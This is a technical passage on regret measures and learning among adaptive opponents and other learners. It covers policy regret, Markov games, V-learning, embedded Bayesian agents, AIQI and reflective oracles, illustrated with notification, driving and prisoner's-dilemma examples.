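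Always sending plain messages has zero policy regret because it is the best fixed choice, but a plan that switches can earn more. An assistant that sends plain messages for 77 days and grabbing ones for the last 23 earns 82.2, because little time is left for the lost responsiveness to matter. This form of policy regret compares the learner only with fixed choices, so it doesn't penalize a learner for missing such a plan.

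The two measures can conflict even when the opponent has a short memory. In *Policy Regret in Repeated Games*, Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018) give an example in which only the learner's last two actions matter. If those two actions match, the learner gets 1/2 for repeating the action and 1 for switching. If they differ, it gets 0 whatever it does next. The best strategy is to repeat one action, which earns $T/2$ over $T$ steps. But its external regret is also about $T/2$, because switching would have earned a higher reward at every step. A learner with low external regret earns almost nothing in this game.

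The same paper also proves a more reassuring result about two players who both use "stable" no-regret algorithms, such as multiplicative weights or EXP3. Stability means that a player's strategy would have been much the same on average if the other player's last $m$ moves had been different. Low external regret then implies low policy regret, but this version of policy regret misses slow change because it counts reactions only to the last $m$ moves, with $m$ small compared with $\sqrt T$. In the notification example, ten days of plain messages would have raised responsiveness by about 10%, which is less than the 25% advantage of grabbing, so always grabbing still has zero regret with a ten-day window.

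### A remedy that needs no model

If the opponent forgets, a model-free learner can keep policy regret low by holding each choice long enough to see the reaction. Arora, Dekel and Tewari's method groups the steps into batches of length $\tau$ and plays one action throughout each batch. It then gives an ordinary bandit algorithm the average reward, as if the whole batch had been one step. If the opponent remembers at most $m$ steps, only the first $m$ steps of a batch reflect earlier choices. For a bandit algorithm with external regret $R(J)$ over $J$ steps, the policy regret is at most

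$$\tau\, R\!\left(\frac{T}{\tau}\right) + \frac{Tm}{\tau} + \tau .$$

With EXP3 and a suitable batch length, this grows like $T^{2/3}$ instead of $\sqrt T$, and Arora, Dinitz and colleagues note that no bandit algorithm can improve on this rate in general. The guarantee is agnostic, meaning that the learner has no hypotheses about the opponent. The opponent may change how it reacts over time, as long as its memory stays short.

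Learning in batches is slower. Suppose the person forgets each grabbing message after 30 days. Always grabbing then settles at $0.99^{30} \approx 0.74$ a day, compared with 0.8 for the plain style. Over a million days, with batches of 1,000, the bound is about 84,000, or 0.084 a day. The styles differ by only 0.06 a day, so the theorem would not rule out an assistant that grabbed for the whole million days. A company could pool data from many people, but each person would have to receive the same style long enough to adapt to it.

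The method also treats every option separately, so like EXP3 it becomes impractical when each option is a whole policy.

### Cooperation as a reaction to history

So far the benchmark has been a fixed action, but against an opponent who reacts, the best behaviour may be to react as well. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*, use these payoffs, with the row player's first:

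| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 0.6, 0.6 | 0, 1.0 |
| Defect | 1.0, 0 | 0.2, 0.2 |

Defecting gives a player a higher payoff whatever the other player does in the same round. So if both players minimize external regret, both end up defecting, and each gets 0.2 a round. If both use tit-for-tat, cooperating at first and then copying the other's previous move, each gets 0.6 a round.

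Yet tit-for-tat has an external regret of 40 over those 100 rounds, because defecting would have earned 1.0 instead of 0.6 each round if the other player had kept cooperating. In fact, a player who always defects against tit-for-tat earns 1.0 once and 0.2 in each of the other 99 rounds, for a total of 20.8.

Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues propose a measure called repeated policy regret. A strategy here is a rule that assigns action probabilities to each history of play. Let $U_T(\pi, \sigma)$ be the learner's expected total reward when it follows the sequence of strategies $\pi$ and the opponents follow $\sigma$. Repeated policy regret is

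$$\max_{\pi' \in \mathcal C}\, U_T(\pi',\sigma) \;-\; U_T(\pi,\sigma),$$

where $\mathcal C$ is a set of allowed alternatives. The alternatives can react to history and may even change over time. The opponents keep their rules but respond to the new history that the alternative would have produced. When both players use tit-for-tat, the best alternative is to cooperate until the last round and then defect. That gains 0.4 in total, however long the game lasts, so tit-for-tat has almost no regret.

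No learner can keep this regret low without restrictions on the alternatives and the opponents. Suppose the learner guesses which side of a coin is up, and the opponent always shows the side the learner is less likely to guess, so the learner is wrong at least half the time. If an alternative may change freely from round to round, some alternative would have guessed right every time, and the regret is at least $T/2$. The alternatives must therefore change slowly. They must also have imperfect memory, because an unchanging strategy with perfect memory could count the rounds and look up the right guess for each.

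The opponents' memory must also be limited, and capping how many rounds back they can look is not enough. In another example, an opponent reacts to the learner's opening move in the second round, then repeats its own previous action in every later round. It only ever looks one round back, but its reaction to the opening move lasts forever because it keeps copying itself.

The main condition is therefore that memory fades exponentially. With the last $L$ rounds fixed, changing earlier rounds may alter the probability of an action by a factor of at most $1/(1-\gamma^{L+1})$, for some $\gamma$ below 1. This excludes tit-for-tat, because at $L = 0$ the whole history may alter the probability by a factor of at most $1/(1-\gamma)$, and a single defection moves tit-for-tat's probability of cooperating from 1 to 0.

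One of the paper's three algorithms avoids this problem. It allows a fixed memory length if every player takes each action with at least some minimum probability, as a tit-for-tat player does if it sometimes acts at random. The random actions gradually erase old messages. But the algorithm needs opponents whose rules change slowly, and after each round it uses their whole current rule, not just the action they took. Another relies on an idealized optimizer for a problem that may be intractable. The third considers only deviations in a single round. In simulations of the stag hunt, a game with one good and one mediocre equilibrium, this third algorithm led the players to the good equilibrium more often.

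Opponents that learn slowly remain a problem. A memory that fades this fast can't capture an opponent whose habits change over thousands of rounds, so the theory has to describe that opponent as a sequence of changing rules. Repeated policy regret then holds that sequence fixed, much as external regret holds the other agents' actions fixed.

### Which opponents make learning possible?

The conditions on the opponent become stricter when the learner must choose among whole policies. *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (Nguyen-Tang and Arora, 2024) studies this case in Markov games, where both players' actions determine the reward and the next state. Before each $H$-step episode, the opponent picks a policy in response to the learner's past policies and the one the learner is about to use. Policy regret compares the learner's total reward with that of the best fixed policy,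 given how the opponent would have responded to that fixed policy. If the opponent plays its best response to the learner's current policy, this benchmark is the value of the best policy the learner could publicly commit to.

Their results depend on what limits the opponent:

| Limits on the opponent | Policy regret over $T$ episodes |
|---|---|
| None | Can be proportional to $T$ |
| Bounded memory | Can be $\sqrt T$ times a factor exponential in $H$ |
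| Bounded memory and a fixed response rule | Can be proportional to $T$ until the learner has tried every policy |
| Bounded memory, a fixed response rule and similar responses to similar policies | About $\sqrt T$ is achievable |

An opponent with bounded memory responds only to the learner's last $m$ policies. Without this limit, an opponent can punish the learner's first choice forever. This is the same problem as in the earlier example of the heaven and hell buttons, except that the opponent, rather than the environment, makes the first choice irreversible.

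The notification example has a milder form of the same problem because the lost responsiveness never comes back. If the person minds attention-grabbing messages, sending one reduces everything the assistant could earn later by 1%. But an assistant that never tries one loses 0.2 a day if the person doesn't mind them. No matter when the assistant first tries one, its loss grows in proportion to the number of days for at least one of these two kinds of people.

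A fixed response rule always gives the same response to the same recent policies. If the rule can change arbitrarily, learning can be exponentially hard even when the opponent ignores the learner. *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents* (Liu, Wang and Jin, 2022) shows that an opponent who secretly picks one of several behaviours at the start of each episode can imitate an environment with a hidden state that changes between episodes. The opponent's action determines where the game goes next at every other step, so it can reproduce the transitions that the hidden state would cause. Some such environments take exponentially many episodes to learn. In one family of games, with $H$ behaviours and $A$ actions, Nguyen-Tang and Arora's lower bound on regret over $T$ episodes is of the order of $\sqrt{T A^H}$. With two actions and 30 steps, the average regret can stay above 0.1 for around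 100 billion episodes, ignoring constants.

An opponent can defeat every learner even if it follows a fixed rule and remembers only one episode. In the proof, the game passes through the same states whatever the players do, and only the opponent's last action affects the reward. The opponent takes the rewarding action if the learner uses one secret policy, and the worthless action otherwise. When a policy fails, the learner finds out only that it was not the secret one, so it has to try the possible policies one by one. With 10 steps, 10 states and two actions, there are $2^{100}$ of them.

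Nguyen-Tang and Arora rule out such opponents by imposing a condition they call consistency. If two of the learner's policies prescribe the same behaviour in a given state at a given step, the opponent must respond to both in the same way there. The learner then only needs to find out how the opponent responds to each action in each state at each step, which in the example means 200 responses instead of $2^{100}$.

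They argue that a self-interested opponent has reason to be consistent, since arbitrary responses don't serve its interests. But an opponent that plans ahead can be inconsistent. Whether a driver should pull out now may depend on whether the car will brake at the next step, so the driver's best responses to two of the car's policies can differ even in situations where those policies act the same way. A driver who has seen the car yield at junctions may also expect it to yield when merging, and the consistency assumption rules out this kind of reputation effect. An approximate version of the assumption allows small departures, but they add a term to the regret that grows in proportion to $T$.

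### Estimating how the opponent responds

Nguyen-Tang and Arora's algorithm for a memory of one episode is model-based and optimistic. It counts how often each combination of state and actions leads to each next state. For each of its own actions in each state and step, it also keeps every model of the opponent's response that fits the data nearly as well as the best one. It calculates the highest value each policy could have under any of these models, adds a bonus for combinations it has rarely seen, and plays the policy with the highest total. The learner loses nothing if that policy does well, and if it does poorly, the new data rule out some of the models that made it look good.

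For $S$ states, $A$ actions of the learner and $B$ actions of the opponent, the leading term of the regret is about

$$\sqrt{H^5 S A^2 B\, T}.$$

With 10 steps, 10 states and two actions each, the average shortfall drops to 1 per episode, out of a possible 10, after about 8 million episodes. This estimate ignores constant and logarithmic factors.

This guarantee assumes that the opponent's responses lie in the learner's class of possible responses. This is easy to satisfy when there are only a few actions, because the class can include every probability distribution over them. Consistency and the fixed rule are more demanding forms of realizability, because they amount to assuming that the opponent belongs to a small class of response rules.

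An opponent with a longer memory keeps responding to the learner's old policy for a while after the learner changes it. Nguyen-Tang and Arora's second algorithm therefore repeats each exploratory policy for $m-1$ episodes and discards that data. It then collects data for many more episodes and eliminates policies that look poor. Its bound also contains a factor of $1/\sqrt{d^*}$, where $d^*$ is the smallest positive probability with which any policy reaches any situation. If some situation comes up once in 10,000 episodes, the factor is 100, and the learner needs 10,000 times as much data for the same average regret. Nguyen-Tang and Arora suspect that some dependence on $d^*$ is unavoidable but could not prove it. This matters for safety because the situations that lead to accidents are often rare.

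Arora (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games*, extends the approach to a learner that sees neither the full state nor the opponent's actions. The learner fits one model of the world and another of the opponent's responses, then picks the policy with the best optimistic value and keeps it for a whole epoch. Each epoch can be up to twice as long as the previous one. If the opponent remembers ten episodes, the learner uses the first nine episodes of each epoch to let the opponent adjust. Over a million episodes, there are about 22 epochs, so about 200 episodes are used for adjustment.

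The learner tests its model after every episode, because relying on a wrong model for long would hurt its performance. If the data make the model much less likely than the best-fitting alternative, the epoch ends at once. Arora proves that without this test, a single badly informed choice can last for a constant fraction of the whole run. The test catches errors in the learner's estimate of the response rule, but it doesn't protect against a change in the rule itself, which the theory assumes doesn't happen.

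The policy regret again grows like $\sqrt T$. For this result, Arora assumes that the true world and the true response rule are in the model class, that the opponent's memory is bounded, and that recent observations reveal enough about the hidden state. Every sequence of events must also have some minimum probability under every model. Arora replaces the consistency assumption with smoothness, which means that the opponent's response may change only in proportion to the change in what it would expect the learner to do, given what the opponent has seen. This allows gradual reactions but still excludes an opponent who switches to a completely different policy after a tiny change in the learner's policy.

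### V-learning

A model-free learner in a game can't rely on ordinary action values, because the value of an action depends on what the opponent does at the same time. V-learning, which Jin, Liu and colleagues (2021) describe in *V-Learning*, keeps a value only for each state and step. An adversarial bandit algorithm, such as EXP3, chooses the action, with a separate copy for each state and step. After each move, the bandit receives the immediate reward plus the value of the next state, and the value of the current state moves towards the same sum:

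$$V_h(s) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,V_h(s) + \alpha\,\big(r_h + V_{h+1}(s') + \beta\big).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $\beta$ is a bonus that encourages exploration. The bandit's guarantee holds whatever the rewards are, so the learner can choose actions without modeling the opponent or even seeing its actions.

When the learner can't see its opponent's actions, achieving low external regret can require exponentially many episodes. Researchers therefore use a weaker benchmark, the Nash value, which in these games is the most the learner could guarantee against any opponent. Earlier work on V-learning bounded regret against this benchmark at about $K^{2/3}$ over $K$ episodes, but the bound was no better when the opponent never changed, even though that problem is much easier.

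Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games*, designed a version that adapts to how much the opponent changes. Their benchmark is the value the learner could guarantee if the opponent were limited, in each state, to the behaviour it actually showed there. This is never lower than the Nash value, and if the opponent never changes, the regret against it equals external regret. Leaving out factors for the size of the game, the regret is about

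$$\min\left\{\sqrt K + (CK)^{1/3},\; \sqrt{LK}\right\}.$$

$L$ is one more than the number of times the opponent switches policy, and $C$ measures how far the opponent's behaviour strays in total from a fixed worst-case mixture. Over a million episodes, the bound is about 1,000 for a fixed opponent, 2,000 for one that switches three times and 10,000 in the worst case.

To achieve this without knowing $C$ or $L$, the learner adds up the differences between its optimistic value estimates and the rewards it receives. When the sum is larger than a fixed opponent could plausibly cause, the learner discards its estimates and starts again. After enough restarts, it also tries a setting suited to opponents who keep changing. This test needs no model, but it can be slow. Its threshold grows with the square root of the number of episodes since the last restart, so after a million episodes without a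 restart, the threshold is at least in the thousands. A change that lowers the learner's reward by 0.1 per episode could then continue for tens of thousands of episodes before the learner reacts.

A learner can also adapt to changes in its opponent without accounting for its own part in causing them. If the assistant always grabs, the person's responsiveness falls to 0.37 by the last day. If the designers treat each day as a separate episode, the benchmark is the total the assistant could guarantee over 100 days at the lowest responsiveness that occurred, which is 37. The assistant earns 63.4, which easily meets the benchmark but is 16.6 less than it would have earned with plain messages.

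Designers can fix this by changing the problem instead of the algorithm. They can let one episode cover all 100 days and include the person's responsiveness in the state, much as Twitter's engineers did with the streak. Learners with or without a world model can then discover that plain messages lead to more reward, and can even find the plan that earns 82.2. But the designers must know which reaction matters and how to measure it, and they need many people who react in roughly the same way, since each person provides only one episode.

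### Limits that bind every learner

The lower bounds for grudges and secret policies apply to learners with and without a world model. In the secret-policy game, the learner would still have to search even if it knew all the rules, because it doesn't know how the opponent will react. Prior knowledge of those reactions would help, and a world model is a convenient place to put it. For example, if an engineer knows that people rarely turn notifications back on and includes that in the model, the planner will avoid driving people to turn them off, without having to learn this from experience. But the engineer could also give a model-free learner a cautious starting policy and forbid certain experiments. Both approaches depend on the engineer being right about how people react.

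A model also doesn't remove the computational difficulty. Liu, Wang and Jin prove that low external regret is computationally hard to achieve even when the learner knows the game exactly and the opponent picks at random from a small, known set of policies, revealing its choice after each episode. The learner has to find one policy that does well on average against all of them, without knowing which one it faces. The model-based algorithms for policy regret have a similar weakness. Nguyen-Tang and Arora's algorithm has to compare every policy in an exponentially large set, so its bound on the number of episodes doesn't limit the computation time.

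Some regret is unavoidable even against an opponent who takes the same action every time. Arora's lower bound shows that any learner facing such an opponent while looking for the best of $d$ options with random rewards has regret of at least order $\sqrt{dT}$.

If artificial agents publish their policies, a learner needs less data to achieve low external regret, but publishing doesn't help in general with policy regret. For external regret, Liu, Wang and Jin give an algorithm whose regret grows like $\sqrt K$ against arbitrary opponents who reveal their policy after each episode, as long as the benchmark contains only policies that depend on the current state. For policy regret, the learner also needs to know how the opponent would have responded to policies the learner didn't use. The opponent would have to publish its rule for responding to each policy, which a person who hasn't yet worked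 out how to respond can't do.

All these algorithms learn how other agents react by provoking reactions. To learn how drivers respond to a pushy car, the car has to be pushy for long enough that they adapt. A regret bound of order $\sqrt T$ allows this because the average regret per episode shrinks as $T$ grows, but the pushy driving also harms the other drivers, and the bound covers only the car's reward. If the drivers don't forget, the experiment also changes the traffic the car drives in afterwards.

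## Must an agent model other learners in order to deal with them?

Meulemans and colleagues argue that an agent among other learners needs to predict how they will react to its actions, because its past data describe them as they were before they learned. A car that could make such predictions, for example, would not have to try pushy driving to find out how other drivers react. However, Kim and Lee proved that an agent can do nearly as well as possible among other learners while predicting only its own future reward. Both results assume a grain of truth, meaning that the hypotheses the agent considers include the true one. This assumption is much harder to satisfy when the agents are all predicting each other.

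### Looking back and looking ahead

Suppose a car earns 1 for merging if the next driver makes room, 0 for merging if the driver doesn't, and 0.5 for waiting. Drivers make room 70% of the time at first, but the car annoys them, so the rate drops by one percentage point a week and reaches 50% after 20 weeks. A learner that estimates the value of merging by averaging its last ten weeks of data overestimates the rate by about five points, so it keeps merging for about five weeks after waiting has become the better choice. A learner with a good model of how drivers change could stop on time. If the model also covered what annoys drivers, the car could merge less from the start.

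Some recent methods estimate how an agent's actions will affect what other agents learn. Meulemans and colleagues object that these methods often assume the other agents are not doing the same, so when two such agents meet, each has a wrong model of the other. Correcting the models leads to a regress, because the first agent must predict the second, which is predicting the first, and so on.

Their answer is an agent that also predicts itself. AIXI's hypotheses cover only the percepts (observations and rewards) that follow each action. The hypotheses of an embedded Bayesian agent are whole universes, which also give probabilities for the agent's own actions, because the agent is part of the world that the others are trying to predict. The agent predicts with their weighted average $\rho$. To choose an action after a history $h$, the simplest version does three things for each possible action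 $a$:

1. It updates the weights as if it had just observed itself taking $a$.
2. It uses the new weights to predict the next percept $e$.
3. It predicts everything after that, including its own later actions, and works out the expected return.

It then takes the action with the highest value of

$$Q_\rho(h,a) = \mathbb{E}_{e \sim \rho(\cdot \mid ha)}\big[(1-\gamma)\,r + \gamma V_\rho(hae)\big],$$

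where $V_\rho$ is the expected return if the agent and its surroundings carry on as predicted. The factor $1-\gamma$ keeps returns between 0 and 1. If the agent's choices keep improving, its predictions of its own behaviour come to include further improvement. Its predictions of the other agents can include their learning in the same way.

### When an action is evidence about others

Because the agent updates on its own action, it can treat that action as evidence about similar agents. Suppose two copies of a program play the prisoner's dilemma once. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. As before, defecting earns more whatever the other player does, here by one unit. But the copies always make the same choice, so each can get only 2 or 1, and an embedded agent will cooperate if it knows this. Its choice doesn't cause the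 other copy's choice, but the agent can infer one from the other with certainty. Philosophers disagree about whether such evidence should count in a decision. Meulemans and colleagues adopt the view of evidential decision theory, which counts it, rather than causal decision theory, which does not.

An agent that isn't sure whether it faces a copy can find out by playing repeatedly. Suppose two copies each start out thinking there is a 10% probability that the other is a copy, and care only about the current round. With these payoffs, an agent cooperates once it thinks the other is more likely than not to be a copy. Both therefore defect at first, and each shared defection is evidence that they are alike. If an unrelated player would defect with probability one half in each of the first few rounds, the probability of a copy rises to 47% after three rounds and 64% after four, so both agents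 cooperate from the fifth round on. An agent that was playing an unrelated defector would lose one unit in the fifth round and then know that the other player was not a copy.

Agents with stronger initial doubts about facing a copy never start cooperating. Suppose agents initially assign a 2% probability to facing an unrelated player who always defects. No number of shared defections can distinguish such a player from a copy, so the agents eventually cooperate only if their initial probability of facing a copy is above about 2%.

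Meulemans and colleagues argue that an agent should assign substantial prior probability to others being similar to it, because similar agents are simpler to describe together. If describing one agent takes 1,000 bits, describing two unrelated agents takes about 2,000, but describing two copies takes little more than 1,000. A shorter description also lowers the upper limit on a Bayesian predictor's total error, so allowing for copies roughly halves this limit when the other agent is a copy. However, the agent may then be slower to learn about others who are unlike it.

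### What embedded agents converge to

Embedded agents whose priors contain a grain of truth come to predict accurately what happens around them. How they then behave depends on what they can observe.

Meulemans and colleagues begin with repeated games in which players see each other's moves and know their own payoffs. They prove that embedded agents come arbitrarily close to a subjective embedded equilibrium. Each agent then plays a best response to its own beliefs, which are nearly right about what will happen but may be wrong about what would follow from actions the agent never takes. If all agents start from the same prior, their play approaches a stricter embedded equilibrium, in which they also evaluate untried actions in the same way. Mutual cooperation between copies is an example.

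The economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that when ordinary Bayesian agents play this kind of game, their play approaches a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing policy while the others keep theirs. In a prisoner's dilemma played only once, the only Nash equilibrium is for both players to defect.

The guarantee nearly disappears when agents see only part of what happens and have to learn their rewards, because any set of deterministic policies, in any environment, is a subjective equilibrium under some beliefs. For example, a car that believes merging always causes a crash will always wait, so it never observes anything that contradicts the belief. It would have to explore to correct it. A Bayesian agent explores when it expects the information to be valuable enough, but Meulemans and colleagues note that this is often too little to overcome a firm expectation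 of disaster. They leave stronger forms of exploration for embedded agents to future work.

### An agent that predicts only its own returns

Kim and Lee's model-free agent, Universal AI with Q-Induction (AIQI), explores at a constant rate. It first simplifies the returns it has to predict, counting only the rewards of the next $H$ steps and rounding the result down to one of $M$ levels:

$$z_t = \frac{1}{M}\left\lfloor M(1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{H-1}\gamma^k r_{t+k}\right\rfloor .$$

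The agent learns from past returns by inserting each one into its history just after the corresponding action. A return takes $H$ steps to complete, so the agent inserts one every $N$ steps, where $N \ge H$. With $H=66$ and $N=104$, the agent at step 1,000 uses a history with returns inserted at steps 896, 792, 688 and so on. The return for step 896 covers rewards up to step 961, which are all known by step 1,000. At step 1,001, the agent uses the returns for steps 897, 793 and so on. It therefore rotates through 104 predictors.

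Each predictor is a Bayesian mixture of hypotheses about how the return depends on the history and the next action. The agent computes the average predicted return for each action. With probability $1-\tau$ it takes the action with the highest average, and otherwise it picks an action at random. The exploration rate $\tau$ never falls.

Kim and Lee prove that, with suitable parameters and a grain of truth, the agent's policy almost surely comes within any chosen tolerance $\varepsilon$ of the best value still achievable, and stays there:

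$$\limsup_{t\to\infty}\,\big(V^*(h_{<t}) - V^\pi(h_{<t})\big) \;\le\; \varepsilon .$$

Here $h_{<t}$ is the history before step $t$, and values lie between 0 and 1. For a discount factor of 0.9, the parameters are:

| Parameter | Requirement | $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | $\varepsilon = 0.05$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration rate $\tau$ | at most $\varepsilon(1-\gamma)/10$ | 0.001 | 0.0005 |
| Return levels $M$ | at least $10/(\varepsilon(1-\gamma))$ | 1,000 | 2,000 |
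| Horizon $H$ | smallest with $\gamma^H \le \varepsilon(1-\gamma)/10$ | 66 | 73 |
| Period $N$ | at least $H + \log_\gamma(\varepsilon/5)$ | 104 | 117 |

### Why it works

The proof first shows that the predictions converge to the true distribution of returns along the history that occurs, because the predictors' classes contain that distribution. But the agent also needs accurate predictions of what it would gain by departing from its usual behaviour, and constant exploration makes these possible. With two actions and $\tau = 0.001$, each action has a probability of at least 0.0005 at every step, so any short detour from the usual behaviour could happen. Predictions that are accurate enough overall must then be accurate for these detours too. The margin between $H$ and $N$ ensures that the inserted returns the agent needs are complete before a detour begins.

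An agent with accurate predictions loses little through any single choice. At a tolerance of 0.1, it loses at most 0.002 per step from each of rounding, cutting off the horizon and exploring, or at most 0.006 in total.

The last part of the proof uses this to bound the total loss. The agent's current shortfall is at most its one-step loss plus $\gamma$ times its expected shortfall one step later. Applying this 39 times leaves a remainder of $0.9^{39} \approx 0.016$, and the one-step losses add up to at most $0.006/(1-0.9) = 0.06$. The total stays within the tolerance if prediction errors add no more than 0.02.

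The theorem doesn't establish how long this takes. A particular 39-step detour may have a probability of only $0.0005^{39}$, and the proof covers it only once the predictions are accurate to within about $10^{-129}$. A real agent may do well much sooner, but the proof doesn't guarantee it.

Constant exploration creates its own risk. A car that makes ten decisions a second would choose at random about once every 100 seconds, for as long as it drives. The theorem still holds if one of those choices wrecks the car, just as external regret stays low after an irreversible mistake.

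Meulemans and colleagues' criticism of backward-looking learning applies to LinkedIn's assistant but not to this agent, which can consider the hypothesis that the return from merging falls by a point a week. It can then stop merging in time without predicting anything about the drivers. An agent does have to look ahead to deal with other learners, but predicting returns can be enough.

### Several such agents together

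Kim and Lee extend the theorem to several AIQI agents, each of which treats the others as part of its environment. If every agent has a grain of truth and uses the parameters for a tolerance of $\varepsilon/2$, the agents almost surely reach an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which none could gain more than $\varepsilon$ by changing its policy. The right-hand column of the table lists the parameters the agents need for $\varepsilon = 0.1$.

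A best response in this sense accounts for how the others will react from now on, which external regret does not. But unlike policy regret, it ignores what a different start would have achieved. If drivers have already given up on the car, the car only has to do well among those drivers. The equilibrium can also be bad. For example, two agents that always defect in a repeated prisoner's dilemma are in equilibrium, although both would be better off cooperating.

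The experiments do not test this theorem, because none of the opponents learned. Kim and Lee compared computable approximations of AIQI and AIXI in three small tasks: rock-paper-scissors against an opponent with a fixed bias, simplified poker, and a 16-square grid. AIQI did better with the same computing time because it doesn't search through future moves. The AIXI approximation can reach optimal play, but only with far more computation.

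### Learning from someone else's data

The theorem assumes that the agent learns from its own behaviour. If another policy produced the data, AIQI can settle on the wrong action and stay there.

Suppose a car earns 1 for completing a five-step driving manoeuvre, 0 for starting it and breaking off, and 0.2 for not starting. The car learns from logs of human drivers, who complete only 10% of the manoeuvres they start. Starting therefore earns an average of 0.1 in the logs, which is less than 0.2, so the car learns not to start. It has correctly predicted what happens when the human drivers start, but it could have earned 1 by completing the manoeuvre itself.

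Kim and Lee prove that examples like this exist for every horizon of at least two steps. AIXI handles them better. It learns to act optimally from the data if any policy can, because it learns what each step leads to and can then plan a sequence that the human drivers rarely completed.

This weakness comes from predicting the returns of whatever policy produced the data, which some model-free methods don't do. LinkedIn's assistant, for example, values an action by assuming that the best available action follows. If the state records the steps taken so far, the same method should learn from the logs that starting the manoeuvre is worthwhile. A company that wants its cars to learn from human drivers therefore has a reason to avoid AIQI's method, but not necessarily a reason to build a world model.

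### The circle of mutual prediction

AIQI's grain-of-truth assumption is about its own returns. Those returns depend on the agent's later actions, which depend on its predictions, so the assumption refers to the agent itself even when there are no other agents. A lone AIXI avoids this problem because its hypotheses describe only the environment. Embedded Bayesian agents have this self-reference by design. Kim and Lee adapted their proof to Self-AIXI, a model-based agent that predicts its own policy, and that version also needs a grain of truth.

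When agents model each other, each may fall outside the class of programs that the other considers. Suppose each of two agents considers every program that needs at most one second per move. To find a best response, an agent has to work out what all these programs would do, which takes much longer than a second, so its own program is not in the other agent's class. Raising the limit to an hour doesn't help, because finding a best response would then take longer than an hour. Meulemans and colleagues describe the problem more generally. Adding one agent's policy to the other's class changes the other's best response, which may then be missing from the first agent's class.

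Economists have proved that rational players can fail to learn to predict each other even with unlimited computing time. John Nachbar showed in 1997 that in many repeated games, players whose beliefs allow for a broad and even-handed range of strategies cannot both play best responses and learn to predict each other. Dean Foster and Peyton Young showed in 2001 that in some games, rational players who are unsure of each other's payoffs cannot learn to predict each other, whatever learning rule they use. When one player acts on a prediction, the other has a reason to behave differently.

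### Reflective oracles

One theoretical solution gives the agents an oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions no ordinary program can answer. A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "Does this program output 1 with probability greater than $q$?", where the program may consult the same oracle.

A reflective oracle avoids an apparent paradox because it may answer at random when the probability it is asked about exactly equals the threshold $q$ in the question. Suppose a program asks the oracle whether the program itself will output 1 with probability greater than one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Either fixed answer would be false. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 half the time, so the probability equals the threshold and the random answer is allowed.

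Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano proved in 2015 that an oracle can satisfy this rule for all programs at once. An agent that plans with the oracle's help is a program that consults the oracle, so the class of all such programs can include the agents that use the class to make predictions. Kim and Lee use the same construction for hypotheses about returns. Their agent must be able to choose at random between equally good actions, because the oracle's answers may be random in exactly those cases.

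None of this provides an algorithm for a real machine. Some reflective oracles are limit computable, meaning that a program can approach the right answers by repeatedly revising its guesses, but it cannot determine when a guess is good enough. A car that must decide before the next junction would have to act on its latest guess, and the theorem doesn't apply to that guess. The agents must also share one oracle, though an ordinary computable opponent doesn't need one.

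Meulemans and colleagues propose an alternative, the reflective universal inductor. Programs can query it for the predictions of a universal mixture over those same programs. It avoids a technical problem with programs that never finish, but it requires every agent to use the same prior and allows planning only a limited number of steps ahead. Here too, the proof shows that a consistent predictor exists but does not give a procedure for building one.

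### Doing without a true hypothesis

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, drop the requirement that any hypothesis be true. For each decision in a sequence, their bounded rational inductive agent chooses an option, estimates its reward and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. A hypothesis is a rule that recommends an option and promises a reward. It doesn't have to describe the other agents or explain where the reward comes from.

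The agent must satisfy two conditions. In the long run, its estimates must not exceed its actual rewards on average. It must also have a good reason to reject any hypothesis that keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate. To get one, it follows the recommendation in some rounds, which form a test set $M$, and adds up the differences between the rewards $r_t$ and the promises $p_t$:

$$\sum_{t \in M} (r_t - p_t).$$

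The agent may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if this record falls without limit.

Suppose the car can earn 0.5 by waiting, and a hypothesis recommends merging and promises 0.69. If drivers make room 40% of the time, the hypothesis's record falls by an average of 0.29 per test, so the car may reject it. If they make room 70% of the time, the record rises by an average of 0.01 per test. The car must then raise its estimate to at least 0.69 in all but finitely many rounds, and the first condition requires it to earn that much.

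The theory also covers opponents who predict the agent. Suppose a driver has studied the car's program. Merging earns 1 if the driver predicted that the car would wait, and 0 if the driver predicted that it would merge. If the driver's predictions are always right, merging never earns anything. A car that knew everything about itself would face a contradiction, because as soon as it knew it was going to wait, merging would look better. The inductive agent avoids this contradiction. The hypothesis "wait, for a reward of 0.5" is always accurate, so the agent must come to earn at least 0.5 on average, which it can do only by waiting in nearly every round. For the same reason, it learns to take only the closed box in Newcomb's problem.

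External regret is misleading here too, because an agent that waits has a regret of 0.5 per round even though merging would never have earned anything. Oesterheld and colleagues therefore reject low regret as a standard of rationality. An agent with a private source of randomness could achieve low regret, but they show that doing so can require lower actual rewards.

### How an auction produces such an agent

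Oesterheld and colleagues build the agent as an auction among hypotheses. Each hypothesis has an account and bids the reward it predicts, up to its balance. The agent follows the highest bidder's recommendation, uses the bid as its reward estimate, then deducts the bid from the winner's account and adds the reward received. Hypotheses that overestimate rewards deplete their accounts. A small allowance each round ensures that even those depleted by bad luck can eventually bid again.

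In their example, hypothesis $i$ receives $1/(n i^2)$ in round $n$. Over a million rounds, the allowances total about 24, which also limits how far the agent's estimates can exceed its rewards over that period. But the tenth hypothesis would need about $3 \times 10^{21}$ rounds to save 0.5 from its allowance alone. If the allowance were $1/(\sqrt n\, i^2)$ instead, it would need only about 660 rounds, but the estimates could then exceed the rewards by about 3,300 over a million rounds. A designer has to balance accurate estimates against the chance of testing a good hypothesis early, and the order of the list matters a great deal.

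The agent needs slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it considers. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, except in trivial cases, this is unavoidable when the hypothesis class contains everything computable within a given time limit. Two such agents with the same class therefore both fall outside it. This would break the central assumption behind embedded Bayesian agents, but the guarantees for the agents described here still hold.

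### What the theory guarantees, and what it gives up

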